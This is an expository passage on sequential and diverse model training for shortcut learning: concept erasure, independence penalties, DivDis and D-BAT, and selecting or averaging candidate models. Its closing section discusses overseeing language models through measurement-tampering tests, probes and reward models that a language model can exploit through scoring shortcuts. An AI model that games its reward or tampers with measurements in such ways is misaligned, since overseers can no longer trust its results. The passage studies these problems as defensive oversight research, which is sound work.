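*MANCE* (2026) uses a similar pair of checks for methods that erase a concept from a network's representation step by step. It trains a new nonlinear classifier to detect the concept after erasure and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common class. The best step to stop at is the one where accuracy is closest to this baseline, whether above or below, because accuracy below the baseline is a sign of over-erasing. The paper also limits how much the edit may reduce accuracy on a second concept that it should not affect. These checks are stricter than the rule for INLP, which stops as soon as a linear classifier fails to detect the concept.

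### Why validation data with the same shortcut can't decide

In the noisy task, accuracy on held-out images made the same way as the training images would have followed nearly the same pattern as training accuracy. Someone watching validation accuracy would therefore mistake the useful second round for a failure and the return to relying on colour for a recovery.

In ten-class ColoredMNIST, both rules score 100% on such images, so validation accuracy says nothing about which one a model uses.

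These data can still show whether a new model has learned any real pattern. An accuracy of 75% on held-out images, where guessing gives 50%, rules out pure memorisation. A later round should therefore be compared with guessing, not with the previous round. Scrambling the forbidden feature, or testing on examples where the rules conflict, can show whether the pattern is new. Chen and colleagues suggest an OOD validation set as an alternative to the retention check. Such a set, with colour reversed as in the test set, would have revealed the problem in round 3 of the noisy task immediately.

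### How many independent models can exist

In their work on local independence training, Ross and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of models. With D inputs, each model's gradient at a point is a vector of D numbers, and at most D nonzero vectors in D dimensions can be mutually perpendicular. A data set with D inputs therefore supports at most D fully independent models, or only one if the data completely determine the decision boundary.

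In the example with two inputs that are both positive in one class and both negative in the other, the limit of two is right. For images, such as MNIST digits with 784 pixels, the corresponding limit is far too high, because models that follow the same rule can still have perpendicular gradients.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) tightens the limit by counting only directions along the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface on which real examples lie. This limit is still a worst case. In the paper's experiments, the prediction loss stayed high for some of the jointly trained models and converged normally for the rest. The paper suggests using the number of models that converge to measure underspecification, the degree to which the data leave open the choice between predictors. Chak and Anderson propose a similar measure for sequential training, based on how quickly performance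 falls from round to round.

The number of models to train depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. In the intensive-care task with 1,000 training cases, Ross and colleagues got similar improvements from two strongly independent models, with λ = 1, and from thirteen weakly independent ones, with λ of about 0.005. A weak penalty allows more models because their gradients can partly overlap. With two inputs, for instance, three gradients can't all be perpendicular, but they can lie along lines 60 degrees apart, which gives each pair a squared cosine of only 0.25. Ross and colleagues found that the best λ fell steadily as the number of models grew, and they suggest that this trend may describe the ambiguity in a data set better than a single number of models does.

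### Diagnosing a failed round

A round can end with a model that does no better than guessing for three main reasons. There may be no predictive feature left, the penalty may be too strong, or the remaining feature may be too hard to learn with the data and training time available. The following checks help tell them apart:

1. Lower the penalty weight in steps, for example by a factor of ten each time. At each step, measure held-out accuracy with the forbidden features intact and again with them scrambled. If accuracy recovers and survives the scrambling, the penalty was too strong.
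2. If accuracy recovers only when the model uses a forbidden feature, delete the forbidden features from the data where possible and train an ordinary network without a penalty. If this network does well, a usable feature remains and the form of the penalty is at fault.
3. If the ordinary network also fails, train it for longer, on more examples and from several random starts, or use a larger or pretrained network. If held-out accuracy rises, the feature was too hard to learn under the original conditions.
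4. If nothing helps, add an artificial feature that is about as hard to learn as the ones of interest and repeat the original round. If the network finds the artificial feature and nothing else, exhaustion becomes the most plausible explanation.

The first check matters because a small increase in a penalty's weight can abruptly make it outweigh accuracy. Ross and colleagues saw this on two-dimensional data with negative correlation learning, an older joint method that penalises shared errors. A low penalty weight gave two identical models, and a weight of 2 or more reduced one of the models to guessing. They had to search repeatedly between 1 and 2 for the highest weight at which both models were still at least 90% accurate in training. Local independence training was much less sensitive to its penalty weight, λ, and gave similar results over several orders of magnitude.

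A gradual loss of accuracy is harder to interpret. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) argues that when underspecification is the main problem, extra constraints should not reduce accuracy on data like the training data, because other equally good predictors are available. A steady fall as the penalty rises therefore suggests that the model is losing a feature that helps prediction, but that feature may be the shortcut. In noisy ColoredMNIST, moving from colour to shape lowers accuracy by ten points even when everything works as intended.

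Deletion has a weakness of its own, because it can damage the features that remain, as INLP did in the earlier Gaussian example.

The third check matters because a later rule can need more data than the first, as the top-row rule did on Toy Color. The corner rule needed little data. When Ross and colleagues masked every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask.

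It also helps to know the highest accuracy one could expect for each block. In Teney and colleagues' four-block images, this was only 68.7% for the photograph, so a later-round model that scored 62% on it would be doing fairly well, although 62% would be poor for the digit.

Even when all four checks suggest that no features remain, the conclusion applies only to the network and training method used. A different network might still find another feature. On two-class tasks, a third D-BAT model can't disagree with both earlier models where they disagree with each other, so a failed third round is only weak evidence that the data has no features left.

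### Does the number of rounds count the features?

The number of successful rounds is not necessarily the number of features in the data. With INLP, researchers have sometimes taken the number of directions removed before a linear classifier fails as the number of dimensions that a concept occupies. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that this count can change even when the information in the data stays the same.

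In one example, S and N are independent, normally distributed numbers, and the label depends only on whether S is positive. If the two inputs are S and N, the first classifier uses S. Projecting out that direction leaves only N, which is independent of the label, so the count is one.

Now let the inputs be S + N and N. The information is the same, since subtracting the second input from the first recovers S. The first classifier does this with weights (1, −1). But the projection leaves the perpendicular direction, (1, 1), which gives S + 2N. This still contains some of S and predicts the label with about 65% accuracy, so INLP needs a second round.

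Jin and colleagues also tested this on finite samples. In the original coordinates, the procedure stopped after one removal in all 20 runs. With each of five changes of coordinates like the one above, it made at least two removals in every run. The number of removals stays the same if the definition of "perpendicular" changes along with the coordinates, for example by using the covariance of the data to measure angles. But the researcher chooses that definition, so the number still depends on more than the concept.

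A 2024 experiment shows how large the overcount can become when every perpendicular direction is treated as a new feature. It used steering vectors, which are added to a language model's internal activity to change its output. One vector, added at layer 8 of the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, made it answer ordinary requests with computer code. The experiment then searched for more vectors that produced the same activity at layer 16, each perpendicular to all the previous ones. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, it found more than 800 with much the same effect.

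The model probably doesn't have 800 separate features for writing code. The search was designed to find vectors with the same effect, and the layers in between are nonlinear, so they can turn perpendicular inputs into similar outputs. The later vectors were also much longer than the first, with a length of about 20 instead of 7. Some of them stopped producing code when scaled down to 7, which suggests that they may not be directions the model normally uses. The 800 vectors also can't all contain a large part of one shared "code" direction, because the squared cosines between that direction and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. With 800 vectors, the typical cosine would be at most about 0.035.

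Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) report a related but weaker result in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They took steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, and added a random perpendicular vector to each. In two language models, this changed the measured trait by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. They explain that some directions have almost no effect on the output, so a steering vector can include them without changing what it does. The experiment shows that part of a steering vector can have almost no effect, but not that the perpendicular part could produce the trait by itself.

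In sequential training, banning one direction may still let the next model use the same feature through another direction, as Yunis suspected had happened in his larger networks. There would then be more rounds than features. There can also be fewer rounds than features, as when the first model learns a diagonal boundary and find-another-explanation fails after one round.

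## Choosing among the finished models or combining them

Training the sequence produces several models that may fit the training data about equally well. Choosing among them requires other information, such as an expert's knowledge or labels from the setting where the model will be used. The alternative is to combine them by averaging their predictions or distilling them into one network as Bonsai does.

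### Asking an expert

In the intensive-care study, Ross and colleagues discussed with two doctors how the models' input gradients differed. They plotted the distribution of each measurement's gradient across patients. Gradients mostly above zero meant that raising the measurement raised the predicted risk of death.

Most of what the ordinary networks had learned made clinical sense, such as predicted risk rising with age. The exception was creatinine. Its overlap with blood urea nitrogen had hidden its link to higher risk, which one of the jointly trained models recovered.

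Overlap of this kind can reverse the sign of a coefficient without changing any prediction. Suppose urea nitrogen u and creatinine c, on a standardised scale, are equal in every patient. The scores 2u − 0.5c and 0.75u + 0.75c are then both 1.5u. They differ only for an unusual patient whose u and c are not equal. With u = 0 and c = 2, the first score is −1 and the second is 1.5.

The doctors' reading doesn't establish which model predicts better. With the full data, the jointly trained models were no more accurate than ordinary ones. A gradient describes how the model's prediction responds to a change in creatinine, so it doesn't show what would happen to a patient whose creatinine a doctor lowered. Ross and colleagues didn't test whether a model that made more sense to the doctors would keep its accuracy better at another hospital.

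For images, Lee and colleagues suggest comparing heat maps. On MNIST-CIFAR, their two classifiers gave a training image the same label, but one heat map highlighted the digit and the other highlighted the photograph. Someone who knows that the photograph is the reliable feature can choose between the classifiers using that single image, without new labels. Like masking, this works best when the features occupy separate regions.

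### Choosing with a few labels

Suppose every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier has learned the animals and the other the backgrounds. The label of a single image of a cow in the desert shows which is which. DivDis looks for such images as follows:

1. For each unlabelled image from the new setting, add up the differences between the predictions of every pair of classifiers.
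2. Have someone label the images with the largest totals.
3. Keep the classifier that gets the most of them right.

Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default to choose between two classifiers. On MNIST-CIFAR, one label was enough. Labelling about 32 random images also worked there, and has the advantage that people can do it before training ends.

On versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with perfect shortcuts, DivDis with four labels beat two alternatives that used 128. One added the labelled images to ordinary training, and the other, deep feature reweighting, used them to retrain the last layer. The comparison favours DivDis somewhat, because it also trained on unlabelled images in which the shortcut failed.

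The gain was smaller on a naturally occurring shortcut. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a large collection of chest X-rays, where a model can again use a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. The AUC for patients without a drain rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis, while the AUC for those with one barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.902. The researchers had also balanced the unlabelled images so that half showed drains, which requires knowing about the shortcut.

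Selection can't make up for a poor set of candidates. On Waterbirds with a perfect shortcut, using the same selection step to choose between two ordinary networks gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis.

### How many labels it takes

A standard bound gives a number of random labels that is always enough. With n labels, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a model's measured accuracy is off by more than ε/2 to 2e^(−nε²/2). For K models, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most K times as large. If none is, the model with the highest measured accuracy is within ε of the best. Keeping the chance of failure below δ therefore requires

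n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2K/δ).

Choosing among five models (K = 5) with a margin of ten percentage points (ε = 0.1) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes about 1,060 labels. Fifty models would take about 1,520, since K is inside the logarithm, but halving the margin for five models would take about 4,240. Lee and colleagues prove a version in which ε is the gap between the best and second-best models, so the chosen model is the best one.

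These numbers are much larger than 16 because the bound covers the worst case and assumes each model's accuracy is estimated separately. Choosing between models requires only the difference in their accuracy. In a two-class task, only the examples on which two models disagree help measure that difference, because exactly one model is right on each. When the models agree, they are both right or both wrong.

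Suppose the better model is right in 90% of the disagreements. One label from a disagreement then identifies the better model with 90% probability, and a majority of three labels does so with 97% probability. If the two models disagree on most cases, most randomly chosen labels will be useful. If they disagree on only 5%, it takes about 60 random labels to get three useful ones, but anyone with unlabelled data can find the disagreements first and label only those. Choosing is harder when the better model is right in only 60% of the disagreements. Reaching 95% confidence then takes about 65 labels, even if all of them come from disagreements.

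The idea is old in active learning, the study of which examples to label. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) traces it to a 1994 algorithm that requests labels only where the remaining candidate rules disagree.

Labeling the examples on which two models disagree shows which model is better but not how good it is, because both could be wrong where they agree. A small set of labels is also risky when there are many candidates, because a poor model may score well by chance. If 96 models guessed independently on a two-class task, there would be a 64% chance that at least one got 13 or more of 16 labels right.

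Pagliardini and colleagues report D-BAT scores for the better of two models, and picking that model already requires such labels. On ten-class ColoredMNIST, a handful of labels would be enough to tell a model that is close to guessing from one that is about 90% accurate. On Camelyon17, labels were also needed to choose among six penalty strengths, where the differences may be much smaller.

### Choosing from a large collection

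A long sequence, or a search over several penalty strengths, can leave dozens of candidates. To find the best one with few labels, Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, start by giving every model the same probability of being the best. After each label, they multiply a model's probability by 1 − q if it was right and by q if it was wrong, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. A label doesn't change the probabilities if every model gave the same answer, so they choose the example whose label is expected to most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. With q = 0.1, each label multiplies a correct model's probability by nine relative to an incorrect one's. They found that this can put too much trust in a few labels and that a larger q often works better. Across 16 data sets, their method needed up to 94% fewer labels than the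 strongest alternative to find the best model.

Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, improved on this by estimating how often each model confuses each class with every other. They made their first estimates by comparing each model with the combined prediction of all the models. The method found a model within one percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 labels on more than half of 26 tasks, and fewer than 100 labels on more than 80% of them.

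Starting from a consensus is risky when the candidates may share a shortcut. If most of them rely on it, the first estimates will favour those models until the labels correct them. Kay and colleagues' method had trouble on two data sets from earlier sections, though they didn't test it on models trained to rely on different features. The gap between the chosen model and the best one, added up over the first 100 labels, was about 1.6 times as large as with random labelling on Camelyon17 and 2.3 times as large on CivilComments. Part of the problem on CivilComments was that the most accurate model overall was right on 98% of the majority class but 54% of the minority class, so someone who cares about the minority class should measure accuracy on it separately.

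Camelyon17 is also one of the tasks where choosing a model by the supplied validation set lowered test accuracy by more than one percentage point in their experiments. Labels from one hospital not seen in training are an imperfect guide to which model will do best at another.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) extends this approach to language models that write free text. Across 23 data sets, its method needed up to 81.8% fewer annotations than the strongest alternative.

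### Averaging the models

Averaging the models' predicted probabilities requires no labels, and it makes the combined prediction less certain when the models disagree. If one model gives a class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the average is 0.5, even though each model is almost certain. If both give 0.99, the average is also 0.99.

Pagliardini and colleagues first tested this by training pairs of models to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with the digits 2 to 9 as the images to disagree on. They then blended a zero and a one in varying proportions, including some that extrapolated beyond either original. Ordinary pairs were uncertain only near the decision boundary, while D-BAT pairs were also uncertain far from it. The D-BAT pairs' uncertainty varied a lot between runs, which Pagliardini and colleagues attribute to training not targeting the blended images directly.

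In the second test, they trained sets of four models on five CIFAR-10 classes, with D-BAT's models also trained to disagree on images from the other five, and tested them on photographs from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often gave an unfamiliar image a probability above 0.9 for some class, whereas most of D-BAT's highest probabilities were below 0.7. D-BAT was slightly less accurate on the familiar classes, at 91.2% compared with 92%. However, the images used for disagreement were small everyday photographs like the test images, so the result is weaker evidence about very different inputs.

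Averaging can also lower accuracy. The table compares the better of two D-BAT models with the average of both:

| Data set | Source of unlabelled images | Better model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | same distribution as the test set | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Camelyon17 | test hospital | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Camelyon17 | validation hospital | 88.8% | 85.9% |
| Office-Home | same style as the test set | 51.1% | 52.7% |
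| Office-Home | a different style | 51.7% | 54.5% |

With two classes, averaging two models' probabilities gives the answer of the more confident model. Suppose a colour model gives class 1 a probability of 0.98, and a shape model correctly gives class 0 a probability of 0.9. The average probability of class 1 is 0.54, so the combined answer is wrong. Averaging a shortcut model with a sound one therefore turns correct answers into wrong ones where the shortcut fails and the shortcut model is more confident. This makes the average less accurate than the sound model alone, unless the shortcut model corrects at least as many of the sound model's mistakes elsewhere.

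Averaging works better when the models make different mistakes and none is much worse than the rest. Three models that are each 80% accurate, with independent errors, reach 89.6% by majority vote. But if two of the three rely on the same shortcut, the vote follows the shortcut. On Office-Home, averaging two ordinarily trained models gained 1.6 points, the same as averaging two D-BAT models trained with unlabelled images that matched the test style. The benefit there therefore didn't depend on training the models to disagree.

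In the intensive-care study, Ross and colleagues trained five models jointly on 1,000 cases. The distribution of the models' averaged gradients resembled that of a model trained on the full data. They suggest that this may explain why the combined predictions were more accurate than those of ordinary ensembles.

### Sets of models for overseeing language models

Knowledge of the task can sometimes replace labels. In the measurement-tampering tests by Daniels and colleagues, the two classifiers should disagree only when the measurements look good and the outcome is bad, so the classifier to keep is the one that predicts a bad outcome in those cases. This rule would be unreliable if the measurements could also make a good outcome look bad. The tests used small language models, with 350 million and one billion parameters.

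Choosing between classifiers could also help with probes, which are classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) used linear probes to detect factual errors in answers to medical questions. The direction that separated true from false statements was largely stable within medicine but failed on some other question sets, which suggests that the probes partly relied on the structure of the data set. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

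Both results concern individual probes. INLP could supply several candidate probes from the same frozen language model, and a practitioner could then choose one by labeling a few examples from the new setting on which the probes disagree. This would help only if one of the later probes relied on a signal that still predicts the label in the new setting.

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, could pose a harder problem, because the language model can learn to exploit a shortcut in the scoring. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 10, 1 and 1, and each give another answer a 3. Averaging favours the first answer, 4 to 3, even if the 10 comes from a shortcut. Using the lowest score favours the second, but then a low score from a single reward model with a bad rule is enough to reject a good answer.
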